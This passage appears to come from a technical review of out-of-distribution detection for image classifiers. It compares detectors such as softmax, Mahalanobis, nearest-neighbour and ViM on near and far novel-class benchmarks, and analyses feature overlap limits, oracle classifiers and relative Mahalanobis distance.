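Kim and Yoon ran seventeen detectors on all five sets, using three public networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and the transformers Swin-B and ViT-B. The table gives the mean AUROC over the three networks for the softmax baseline and four feature scores. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the third-closest feature in a 1% sample of the training images. NCI, a score based on neural collapse, measures how well the centred feature lines up with the weight vector of the predicted class, and adds a small bonus for long feature vectors:

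$$\text{NCI}(x) = \frac{(h-\mu_G)^\top w_{\hat c}}{\|h-\mu_G\|_2} + \alpha\|h\|_1 ,$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted class and a low value is a sign of novelty.

| Detector | SSB-Hard (near) | NINCO (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.8 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 82.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.5 | 78.0 | 84.9 | 89.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 66.3 | 81.0 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
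| NCI | 67.8 | 80.8 | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| ViM | 69.6 | 82.6 | 93.3 | 92.4 |

All four feature scores beat the softmax baseline on Textures, by 7 to 10 points, but fall below it on SSB-Hard, by 1 to 6 points. On NINCO, the other near-distribution set, three of the four still beat the baseline by 2 to 4 points.

When the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, ViM also accepts 39% of the novel images in iNaturalist and 84% of those in SSB-Hard. The nearest-neighbour detector accepts 57% and 89%. Random scores would lead to 95% being accepted, so on SSB-Hard both detectors reject only slightly more novel images than chance would.

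From Textures to SSB-Hard, the softmax baseline drops by 12 points and the feature scores drop by 22 to 26. Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet sets by difficulty, so some gap between near and far sets was certain, but the sorting doesn't explain why the feature scores drop more than the baseline.

The results for ResNet-50 also match earlier ones. For plain Mahalanobis distance, Zhang and colleagues report 55.4% across the two near sets and 74.3% across the three far sets, and Kim and Yoon's figures average 54.9% and 74.3%. This is a check on the code more than an independent replication, since both groups used the same public network and images.

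### What changes with the network

The results differ greatly between networks, which the averages don't show. The next table lists how many points each feature score gains or loses relative to the softmax baseline, with SSB-Hard first and Textures second in each cell.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | −24.8 / +7.2 | +3.3 / +8.3 | +2.4 / +4.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | −11.8 / +14.0 | +0.6 / +10.1 | −2.5 / +5.5 |
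| NCI | −5.8 / +10.6 | −0.9 / +7.4 | −2.6 / +2.7 |
| ViM | −7.1 / +15.5 | +3.2 / +8.7 | +0.3 / +5.5 |

In all twelve comparisons, the feature score does better relative to the baseline on Textures than on SSB-Hard. AUROC itself is also 15 to 26 points lower on SSB-Hard than on iNaturalist for all five detectors on all three networks.

Whether a feature score falls below the baseline depends on the network. All four do on ResNet-50, but only NCI does on Swin-B. Mahalanobis distance is the best of the five scores on SSB-Hard with both transformers, even though it has the worst average. That average of 64.5% comes from 47.3% on ResNet-50, which is slightly worse than chance, and 74.6% and 71.4% on the transformers.

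That ResNet-50 result is not specific to near-OOD classes either. Mahalanobis distance on ResNet-50 reaches only 64.2% on iNaturalist, about as far behind the baseline as on SSB-Hard. Of the five sets, it performs well only on Textures.

Networks of the same type can also differ widely. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compare two transformers pretrained on the larger ImageNet database. With Mahalanobis distance, SwinV2-B accepts 58.2% of NINCO images, while a ViT-B trained with carefully chosen augmentation and regularisation accepts 31.3%. SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%.

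Every detector tested does worse on SSB-Hard. Kim and Yoon tested 22 detectors, including five recent ones in their appendix, and the highest AUROC on SSB-Hard with any of the three networks was 78.2%, compared with 98.0% on iNaturalist. Zhang and colleagues had already found that, on ImageNet, detectors that did better on far-OOD sets also tended to do better on near-OOD sets, but the near-OOD gains were smaller. They suggest that the gains were smaller partly because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data.

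### Near and far results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, three times with different random seeds. To tune the detectors, they set aside 1,000 test images from the training classes and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that don't appear in the OOD test. Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test images themselves, which makes the results look better than they would be in use.

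The far sets are the same for both networks, and each near group consists of the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for each group. The nearest-neighbour figure for CIFAR-100's near group comes from *OODD* (2025), which uses the same benchmark and networks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
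| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| ViM | 88.7 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 81.7 |

On CIFAR-10, detection drops only 2 to 6 points from the far sets to the near sets, and three of the four feature scores still beat the softmax baseline on the near sets. The CIFAR-100 results look more like those on ImageNet. Three feature scores beat the baseline by 4 to 5 points on the far sets, but none beats it on the near sets.

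Far sets are not always easier than near ones. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the softmax baseline does worse on the far sets than on the near ones. Its lowest score in Kim and Yoon's single-dataset results is 74.5%, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 78.5% on CIFAR-10 images.

Two feature scores on CIFAR-10 also accept nearly all handwritten digits as familiar. Kim and Yoon report that, at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10's own test images, Mahalanobis distance accepts 98% of the digits and ViM accepts 97%. For CIFAR-100 images, the shares are 64% and 57%. Mahalanobis distance still has an AUROC of 86.6% on the digits because most of them score as less familiar than most CIFAR-10 images, but fall just short of the threshold for rejection.

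Error rates from different papers may not be comparable. For the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits, *OODD* reports an AUROC of 80.9% and an FPR@95 of 55.6% on CIFAR-100's near group. Kim and Yoon's figures for the same two datasets average 80.8% and 76.1%. Both papers used ResNet-18 networks from the OpenOOD project. The FPR@95 figures probably differ because the OpenOOD benchmark's FPR@95 is the share of familiar images rejected, while Kim and Yoon's is the share of novel images accepted.

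### Why CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is easier than the reverse

Detectors are much better at flagging CIFAR-100 images with a network trained on CIFAR-10 than at flagging CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100. Both tests use the same images, all drawn from the larger Tiny Images collection, so a difference in style can't explain the gap.

One cause is that the CIFAR-100 network is less confident on its own classes. It classifies 77.25% of its familiar test images correctly, compared with 95.06% for the CIFAR-10 network. A misclassified familiar image often receives a low top probability, as a novel image does, so each such error tends to lower the AUROC.

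A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that misclassified familiar images are indistinguishable from novel ones, so that the AUROC for them is 50%. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and $A$ is the AUROC for correctly classified images alone, the measured value is

$$\text{AUROC} = aA + (1-a)\cdot 0.5 .$$

Solving for $A$ removes the effect of the errors. The table applies this correction to Kim and Yoon's AUROCs, using accuracies from Zhang and colleagues. The last two columns give the difference in points between the two directions, before and after the correction.

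| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 novel | Difference | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.1 | 78.5 | 8 | 1 |
| NCI | 87.2 | 78.3 | 9 | 3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.7 | 75.0 | 14 | 8 |
| ViM | 87.2 | 70.9 | 16 | 12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 85.7 | 56.5 | 29 | 29 |

Classification errors could therefore explain most of the difference for the softmax baseline. They explain much less of it for scores that measure distances or residuals, and none of it for Mahalanobis distance. The 50% is an assumption that fits the softmax score best, because a misclassified image may still have a feature close to some class mean.

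The number of classes probably accounts for part of the rest. A CIFAR-100 network has a hundred class means, so a novel feature has ten times as many chances to land near one as in a CIFAR-10 network. It also learns each class from 500 training images instead of 5,000, which makes the estimated means less precise. Its class-mean subspace has up to 99 dimensions, compared with at most nine for CIFAR-10, so a novel feature has less room to fall outside it.

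The average also depends on which novel classes are tested. In the easier direction, where the detector is trained on CIFAR-10, oak trees and other easy CIFAR-100 classes raise the average. Many other CIFAR-100 classes are animals or vehicles, like all of CIFAR-10's classes.

Networks can still tell the images apart in the harder direction. Winkens and colleagues trained networks on both datasets with labels for all the classes, and these networks gave only about 7% of the probability to CIFAR-100 classes even for the most confusable CIFAR-10 class. Most of the information needed to separate the two datasets is therefore in the images, but the CIFAR-100 classifier or the score fails to use it.

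The asymmetry also appears with CLIP features. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a CLIP-based detector that reaches 91.8% with CIFAR-10 as the known set and 84.2% with CIFAR-100. The difference is about 8 points, the same as for the softmax baseline. CLIP's features are better in both directions, but the detector still has to separate novel classes from a hundred known classes in one case and ten in the other.

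### Training classes in the OOD test sets

An OOD test can make a detector look worse than it is if some of the supposedly novel images show objects from the training classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected the OOD sets commonly used for ImageNet and found photographs containing objects from ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts such a photograph is right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. To avoid this, they built NINCO and checked every image in it for ImageNet objects.

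The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. If a share $q$ of the OOD images really shows familiar classes, and a detector scores them like other familiar images, then

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-q)\cdot\text{true AUROC} + q\cdot 0.5 .$$

Tiny ImageNet gives a realistic value for $q$ of about 0.25. Its test set has 10,000 images, and *OpenOOD* removed 2,502 of them because their classes overlapped with CIFAR-100. If those images had stayed in, a detector with a true AUROC of 82% would have scored 74%, and a true lead of 8 points over another detector would have shrunk to 6.

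Contamination may contribute to SSB-Hard being so much harder than NINCO, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If the novel images in both sets were equally difficult and only SSB-Hard contained familiar objects, we could use Kim and Yoon's averages to solve the formula for the contaminated share, $q$. This gives 28% for the softmax baseline, 47% for nearest neighbours and 48% for Mahalanobis distance, but the share must be the same for every detector because they are tested on the same images. The drop also appears on NINCO alone, where all five detectors do 7 to 11 points worse than on iNaturalist.

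Other flaws make a test too easy. Zhang and colleagues left out two once-popular test sets, resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and of the LSUN scene collection, because the images had obvious artefacts. A detector can pick up on the artefacts without recognising anything about the objects.

### Rankings that change with the dataset

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, asked whether any detector is generally better than the others. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested the detectors on 16 pairs of known and novel datasets, without tuning on any novel images. One of the detectors was ODIN, which softens the softmax probabilities and slightly perturbs each input before scoring it. The table shows the number of dataset pairs, out of 16, on which the first detector in each comparison had the higher AUROC.

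| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance over maximum softmax probability | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis distance over ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| ODIN over maximum softmax probability | 14 | 13 |

Tajwar and colleagues conclude that none of these methods is inherently better. The first column alone is weak support for this, since 14 wins out of 16 is a clear lead. The reversal with less data is more convincing, and they attribute it to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples. Win counts don't measure how large the wins and losses were, and they also depend on which pairs are in the test. A collection with many far-OOD pairs would favour the detectors that do well on those.

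Two artificial two-dimensional datasets show how the order of the detectors can flip. In the first, the novel points lie far from both known classes and the boundary between them. A linear classifier becomes more confident the further a point is from its boundary, so the softmax score ranks every novel point as more familiar than every known one, for an AUROC of 0%. Scoring points by their distance to the nearest training point gives an AUROC of 100%.

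In the second case, the known classes are spread out and the novel points sit close to the boundary, near a few stray training examples. The softmax score reaches 100% because the classifier's confidence is low there, while the distance score falls to 32.5%. Near-OOD images can resemble this case. A novel class that shares features with two known classes may land between them, where confidence is low but the training data is close.

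Later studies confirm that the ranking of detectors is unstable. Zhang and colleagues compared some forty methods and found that none was consistently best. Among detectors that need no retraining, nearest neighbours scored highest on CIFAR-10's near sets, at 90.6%, but on ImageNet's near sets it scored 71.1%, about 5 points below the softmax baseline. ASH, which removes small feature values and adjusts the rest, led the same group on ImageNet's near sets with 78.2% but trailed the baseline by 13 points on CIFAR-10's.

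Changing the network can alter a detector's rank even more. In Kim and Yoon's tests, a version of ASH averaged 89.7% over the five OOD sets with ResNet-50, the second-highest result among seventeen detectors. With Swin-B and ViT-B it averaged about 23%, so it usually scored novel images as more familiar than known ones.

Claros Olivares and Brockmeier compared detectors on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer, using statistical tests on the detectors' ranks. They removed misclassified familiar images from the OOD comparison so that detectors would get no credit for flagging ordinary mistakes. Under stronger shifts, scores based on feature geometry performed best on the convolutional network. GradNorm and the reconstruction error from a nonlinear version of principal component analysis were the most consistent scores on the transformer. However, some of the mid-distance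 test sets include the resized LSUN images that Zhang and colleagues rejected, so resizing artefacts may explain part of the success under stronger shifts.

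## Distinctions the classifier never learned

A detector that uses only features cannot separate two images if the network gives them the same features. Training makes this likely for similar classes. It changes the features only to lower the classification loss, which depends only on how well the network tells the known classes apart. To separate cats from airplanes and trucks, a network can use fur, eyes and rounded outlines. Dogs have these too, and because the training data contains no dogs, giving dogs and cats the same features does not increase the loss.

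Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) to about 95% accuracy, and tested it with dogs as the novel class. When they plotted the features along the two directions of greatest variation, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

A classifier can confuse a novel class with a known one even when the two look different to us. Li and colleagues also trained LeNet-5, a very small network, to separate automobiles from trucks, and it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. The dogs apparently had the features it had learned to associate with trucks.

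Detection can work much better when the classifier has learned the distinction. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on all the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, then fitted the detector without one class or a group of five. Li and colleagues' detector was likewise fitted without dogs, but Balachandran's networks had trained on the missing classes. In 20 such tests, the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 81% to 100%. The comparison with the dog experiment is loose, because Balachandran's networks were larger and had also trained on ImageNet.

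### A limit on every score computed from the features

The overlap between two feature distributions sets a ceiling on AUROC. Let $P$ be the distribution of features for known inputs and $Q$ the distribution for novel ones, with densities $p$ and $q$. Their total variation distance is

$$t = 1-\int \min(p,q)\,dh .$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The integral is the probability mass that the two distributions share, so each can be split into a shared part $M$ and a part of its own:

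$$P = (1-t)\,M + t\,P', \qquad Q = (1-t)\,M + t\,Q' .$$

AUROC compares a random known input with a random novel one. With probability $(1-t)^2$, both features come from $M$. No score can then do better than chance, so the novel input scores higher half the time, counting a tie as half. In all other cases, the best possible score always ranks the novel input higher. Therefore

$$\text{AUROC} \le \tfrac12(1-t)^2 + \big[1-(1-t)^2\big] = 1-\frac{(1-t)^2}{2} .$$

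The limit is $1-0.81/2=0.595$ for $t=0.1$ and $1-0.25/2=0.875$ for $t=0.5$. For most pairs of distributions, the best possible AUROC is below this limit. For example, it is about 0.83 when both distributions are Gaussian with the same covariance and $t=0.5$.

The limit applies to distances, residuals, norms and logits because all of them are computed from the penultimate features. It would apply even to a detector trained on examples of the novel class, if that detector used only those features. A score that also uses earlier layers can exceed the limit, because those layers may contain information that the penultimate layer has lost.

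A low AUROC, however, doesn't prove that the features overlap. Solving the inequality for $t$ gives $t \ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}$, so the 53.7% for dogs means that $t$ is at least 0.04, but it could be much larger. The plot of dogs and cats shows only two directions of the feature space, so the classes could differ in others.

A large $t$ also doesn't guarantee that a detector can find the difference. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that a detector trained only on known data cannot learn the task in general, even if known and novel inputs never overlap. Any finite sample of known inputs is compatible with infinitely many pairs of known and novel distributions, which have different borders between them. The task becomes learnable under further assumptions, such as a minimum distance between known and novel inputs.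 Distance scores depend on such a gap, which is likely to be small for near-OOD classes.

### The oracle classifier

To estimate how much the features of known and novel images overlap, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the two using labeled examples of both, then measured its AUROC on held-out images. They trained a separate oracle on the features of each of four ImageNet-trained networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and the transformers ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16. The novel images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of ImageNet classes that don't overlap in meaning with the thousand training classes.

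Li and colleagues describe the oracle's shortfall from 100% as irreducible error. The oracle couldn't cleanly separate known images from novel ones in ImageNet-OOD with any of the four networks. The shortfall was still over 5% for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. The best supervised detector in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from ImageNet's own validation images, uses the seven-billion-parameter DINOv3 and still accepts 64.4% of the novel images when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

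Overlap explains only part of the detectors' errors. Li and colleagues compared the oracle with the best of six standard detectors on twelve networks, and the detector did worse on all twelve. They attribute much of the extra error to feature directions that are irrelevant to the novel class but still count towards the distance.

A linear oracle can't establish that the remaining error is "irreducible". Suppose a single feature equals −1 for one known class, +1 for another and 0 for a novel class. A linear score can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing feature value, so the novel inputs outscore half of the known ones, for an AUROC of 50%. The distance to the nearest class mean is 0 for every known input and 1 for every novel one, for an AUROC of 100%. Mahalanobis distance, the score that the oracle is meant to evaluate, is also quadratic in the features, so it can outperform a linear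 oracle. The oracle is also trained on a finite number of images, so a larger sample might reduce its error.

Using only linear classifiers may make little difference in practice, because a feature vector with hundreds of entries can be split along many directions to separate two groups. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, trained both linear and nonlinear oracles on the features of 11 ImageNet networks. The linear oracle averaged 98.9%, and a neural network with two hidden layers averaged 99.1%. These averages combine near and far test sets, so the difference could be larger on the hard ones.

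An oracle can also make the features look more useful than they are. If the novel images all come from one dataset, the oracle may learn to recognise that dataset's typical content or photographic style. Lee and Kang checked for this by training the linear oracle on several novel datasets and testing it on a held-out one. They compared it with a score that needs no novel data, based on the distance to the nearest class mean and the variance of the distances to all the means. The table shows the average AUROC.

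| Known classes | No novel data | Oracle, same novel dataset | Oracle, unseen novel dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 89.1 | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 94.5 | 74.7 |

On CIFAR-100, the oracle loses 20 points on an unseen dataset and falls 6 points below the score computed without novel data. Lee and Kang conclude that most of the oracle's gain came from dataset identity. But a new dataset has new classes as well as a new style, and either could have caused the loss.

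The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of the overlap. It can exceed the true overlap because the oracle is linear and has limited data. It can also understate how often the features fail to capture differences between the objects themselves, because differences in style also lower its error.

### The "wrong questions" thesis

Li and colleagues conclude more broadly from these results that such detectors measure the wrong thing. Feature scores measure whether an input's features are far from those of the training data. Scores based on the classifier's outputs measure whether its prediction among the known classes is uncertain. Neither measures how likely the input is to come from another distribution. They argue that this mismatch is fundamental, and that better scoring rules, larger models and outlier training don't remove it.

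The missing quantity is the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where the two densities describe novel and known inputs. Training data tells us about the denominator but nothing about the numerator. Even a perfect model of the known data can therefore be a poor detector, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Known inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0, novel inputs follow one centred at 2, and both have variance 1. We can work out the AUROC of two detectors:

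- A perfect model of the known data ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is 85.5%.
- A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks inputs by how far to the right they lie. Its AUROC is 92.1%, the best possible.

But the example also supports using distance when we know nothing about the novel inputs. If they were centred at −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while the accurate model's would stay at 85.5%. Distance from the known data is a reasonable measure if novel inputs could lie in any direction, provided they are not close to that data.

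How often learned features separate new classes has to be measured, and the dog experiment is close to a worst case. Because its classifier had only one animal class, general animal features were enough to identify cats. A classifier for all of ImageNet has to separate more than a hundred breeds of dog, which requires details of ears, coats and muzzles that may also distinguish a wolf. Features learned for many classes often separate new ones, as the near-OOD results for CIFAR-10 showed. Li and colleagues themselves write that diverse pretraining makes it possible for a model to tell semantically new classes from known ones.

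Balachandran responds to their paper and presents his results as complementary to it. He describes many novel classes as "decodable but not detectable", meaning that a linear classifier trained with labelled novel examples can separate them but ordinary detectors can't. With a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, such a classifier reached an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours reached 63.5%. By the inequality above, the higher figure requires a total variation distance of at least 0.69. The features therefore contained most of the information needed, but the detectors didn't use it. Some of that information may come from the network's earlier training on ImageNet, so the two datasets' features could overlap more in a network trained only on CIFAR-100.

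He found a similar gap with a language model trained to sort newsgroup posts. When posts about Macintosh hardware were held out as the novel class, the oracle reached 91% and the best detector 57%.

These results support Li and colleagues' claim that detectors fall well short of an oracle. They also suggest that feature overlap is not the main problem in every hard case. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting the properties of materials, tests whether a failure comes from the network or the detectors. It trains a classifier, called a probe, to distinguish known from novel materials using the network's features. If the probe's AUROC is below 55%, the benchmark attributes the failure to the network. If the probe reaches at least 55% and beats the average detector by at least 5 points, it attributes the failure to the detectors. Balachandran's CIFAR-100 result would probably fall into the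 second group. However, the 55% threshold is very low. A probe at 60% passes it, although the features may lack most of the information needed to distinguish known from novel materials.

It is less clear whether the gap between oracle and detector widens as novel classes get closer to the known ones. Balachandran first reported a correlation of −0.79 between the size of the gap and the novel data's distance from the known classes, but later retracted the claim because his measure of distance was itself a detection score, which made the argument circular. With an independent measure of distance, the correlation was −0.035.

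### Domain feature collapse

Specialised classifiers often train on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides of colon tissue. Knowing that an image is a slide and not a photograph doesn't help tell one tissue type from another. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that training therefore discards this information, and that the network can then mistake even a handwritten digit for tissue.

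They support the argument with a theorem. An image $x$ consists of two independent parts, domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, and only $x_y$ determines the label $y$. The network computes a representation $z$ from $x$. The theorem assumes that $z$ is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information about the label, and that it minimises the information-bottleneck loss

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y),$$

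where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $\beta$ is a constant. The conclusion is that $I(x_d;z)=0$, so the representation contains no information about the domain.

A short proof for discrete variables goes as follows:

1. Because $z$ is computed from $x$, $I(x;z)$ equals the entropy $H(z)$, the total information in $z$.
2. Sufficiency fixes $I(z;y)$ at $H(y)$, so minimising $\mathcal{L}$ means minimising $H(z)$.
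3. This entropy is $H(z)=H(y)+H(z\,|\,y)$. It is smallest when $H(z\,|\,y)=0$, which means that $z$ depends only on the label.
4. The label depends only on $x_y$, which is independent of $x_d$. So $z$ contains no information about $x_d$.

Step 3 leaves only the label in the representation, so it removes the domain along with a cat's breed, its pose and anything else that varies within a class. This resembles exact neural collapse, where every training image of a class has the same features. Real networks train with a different loss and compress less, and Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice.

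The theorem also allows images from other domains to land away from the known classes. Suppose $x_d=0$ for every training image, and the network computes $z=g(x_y)+10x_d$, where $g$ gives a class number from 1 to 9. On the training data, $z$ contains no information about the domain and satisfies the theorem. Yet an image from another domain with $x_d=1$ gets a value of at least 11, which is easy to detect. The theorem covers only the training distribution, which excludes novel domains. It shows that the loss doesn't reward separating other domains from the known classes, but a network may still separate them by accident.

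Yang and colleagues tested the idea on 11 single-domain datasets, including satellite images, plant leaves, playing cards and yoga poses. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset as novel classes, repeating this with five random selections. Images from other domains included digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays. The table gives the average AUROC on ten of the datasets, excluding a set of rock photographs that they treat as an outlier.

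| Network | Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Maximum softmax probability | 78.3 | 87.4 |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis distance | 78.4 | 94.4 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 75.8 | 91.0 |
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 65.1 | 99.6 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same network with and without training on the known classes. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC on other domains by about 9 points, which fits the claim that supervised training discards domain information. But it raised the AUROC on new classes from the same domain by about 11 points. Learning to separate the known classes helped the network separate similar new ones, as expected from the reply to Li and colleagues.

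Much of the domain information also remained, since Mahalanobis distance still reached 94.4% on other domains after fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure $I(x_d;z)$ directly and that a detector can fail to use information that is present. Their abstract also overstates one failure. It reports a 53% error rate for a medical classifier on handwritten digits, but in the detailed results for colon tissue, the rate is 38.2% for digits and 53.0% averaged over all the other domains.

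On most of these datasets, new classes from the same domain are still harder to detect than data from other domains. For images of kidney tissue, Mahalanobis distance on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 99.2% on other domains but only 58.0% on new tissue classes.

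## Useful directions outweighed by irrelevant ones in Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance can miss a novel class even when the classifier's features separate it from the known ones. This happens when the novel class differs in only a few directions of feature space. The distance adds up contributions from every direction, so random variation in hundreds of irrelevant directions can hide a clear difference in one.

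### Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions

The within-class covariance $\Sigma$ has $D$ perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_D$, where $D$ is the number of features, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along $v_i$. If $l_i = v_i^\top(h-\mu_c)$ is an input's offset from the mean of class $c$ along $v_i$, then

$$(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{l_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

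Each term is a squared number of standard deviations, so it averages exactly 1 over the training images when measured from each image's own class mean. A direction in which features hardly vary therefore adds as much to a familiar image's score, on average, as the direction in which they vary most. In squared Euclidean distance, it would add only its variance, $\lambda_i$.

An example shows how much this matters. Suppose known inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around a single class mean, with $D$ independent directions. Novel inputs follow the same distribution except for a shift of 5 standard deviations along one direction. That direction alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 99.9%. The full distance does worse:

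1. For a known input, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the total has mean $D$ and variance $2D$.
2. For a novel input, the shifted term has mean 26 and variance 102. The total has mean $D+25$ and variance $2D+100$.
3. The novel total minus the known total has mean 25 and variance $4D+100$.
4. If this difference is roughly normal, the probability that it is positive is

$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{25}{2\sqrt{D+25}}\right),$$

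where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Replacing 25 with the square of the shift gives the general formula, which can be solved for the shift needed to reach a given AUROC.

| Number of directions | AUROC for a shift of 5 standard deviations | Shift needed for an AUROC of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 5.4 |
| 512 | 71% | 7.8 |
| 2,048 | 61% | 10.9 |

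Mahalanobis distance is computed over all of a network's features, of which ResNet-18 has 512 and ResNet-50 has 2,048. Detection depends only on the total squared shift, so a novel class that differs by 1 standard deviation in each of 25 directions is as hard to detect as one that differs by 5 standard deviations in a single direction.

The example is simplified by using a normal approximation, which works well when many independent terms contribute to the sum. It also has a single class mean, while a real detector takes the smallest distance over all classes. In real networks, the terms may rise and fall together, for example because some feature vectors are longer than others. The totals then vary more than the formula assumes, which can lower the AUROC further.

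### The diagnosis on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10

Ren and colleagues were the first to diagnose this problem for near-OOD classes. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the novel data, and compared the average size of each term in the Mahalanobis distance for known and novel test images. The novel images had clearly larger terms only in the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining directions looked alike for the two groups but still contributed a large part of the total distance. The Mahalanobis distance detected the novel images with an AUROC of 74.98%.

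If the later directions only add noise, leaving them out should help. Ren and colleagues tested this with the partial Mahalanobis distance, which sums over a chosen subset of eigenvectors. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) had introduced it a year earlier in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* As Ren and colleagues added directions in order of decreasing eigenvalue, the AUROC rose to 79.72% with 76 directions and then fell. Removing the directions with the largest eigenvalues lowered the AUROC.

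They also reproduced the problem with artificial data. Two known classes had means at −1 and +1 along the first of 1,024 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. Novel points lay at −3 and +3, 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean. The first dimension completely separated known from novel points, but Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 83.13%. The formula above gives 83.4% for a shift of 8, so the irrelevant dimensions account for nearly all of the loss.

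### Relative Mahalanobis distance as a likelihood ratio

Ren and colleagues' remedy was the relative Mahalanobis distance:

$$\text{RMD}_c(h) = (h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c) - (h-\mu_G)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_G).$$

Here $\Sigma_0$ is the covariance of all training features around their overall mean $\mu_G$. The score follows from comparing two explanations of the input. Let $p_c$ be the Gaussian for class $c$ and $p_0$ the single Gaussian for all the training data. The log-density of a Gaussian is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant, so

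$$\max_c \log\frac{p_c(h)}{p_0(h)} = -\tfrac12 \min_c \text{RMD}_c(h) + \tfrac12\log\frac{\det\Sigma_0}{\det\Sigma}.$$

The last term is the same for every input, so relative Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs by how much better the best class fits them than the background does. The idea came from earlier work on generative models, where the raw density was unreliable for OOD detection and a ratio of two densities worked better.

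We can see exactly what the subtraction removes. The overall covariance is the sum of the within-class covariance and the covariance of the class means, $\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + B$. It is always possible to choose coordinates in which $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is diagonal. Each diagonal entry $b_i$ is then the variance between class means divided by the variance within classes. If $u_i$ is the input's coordinate measured from the overall mean, and $m_{c,i}$ is that of the class mean, the score becomes

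$$\text{RMD}_c = \sum_i \left[(u_i-m_{c,i})^2 - \frac{u_i^2}{1+b_i}\right].$$

Where $b_i$ is zero, the class means coincide along coordinate $i$ and $m_{c,i}=0$, so the term is zero for every input. The means of $C$ classes differ along at most $C-1$ of these coordinates. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore depends on at most 9 combinations of features for CIFAR-10 and at most 99 for CIFAR-100, however many features the network has. In Ren and colleagues' artificial data, only the first dimension contributes to the relative distance, which averages about 0 for known points and about 56 for novel points. The AUROC rises to 100%.

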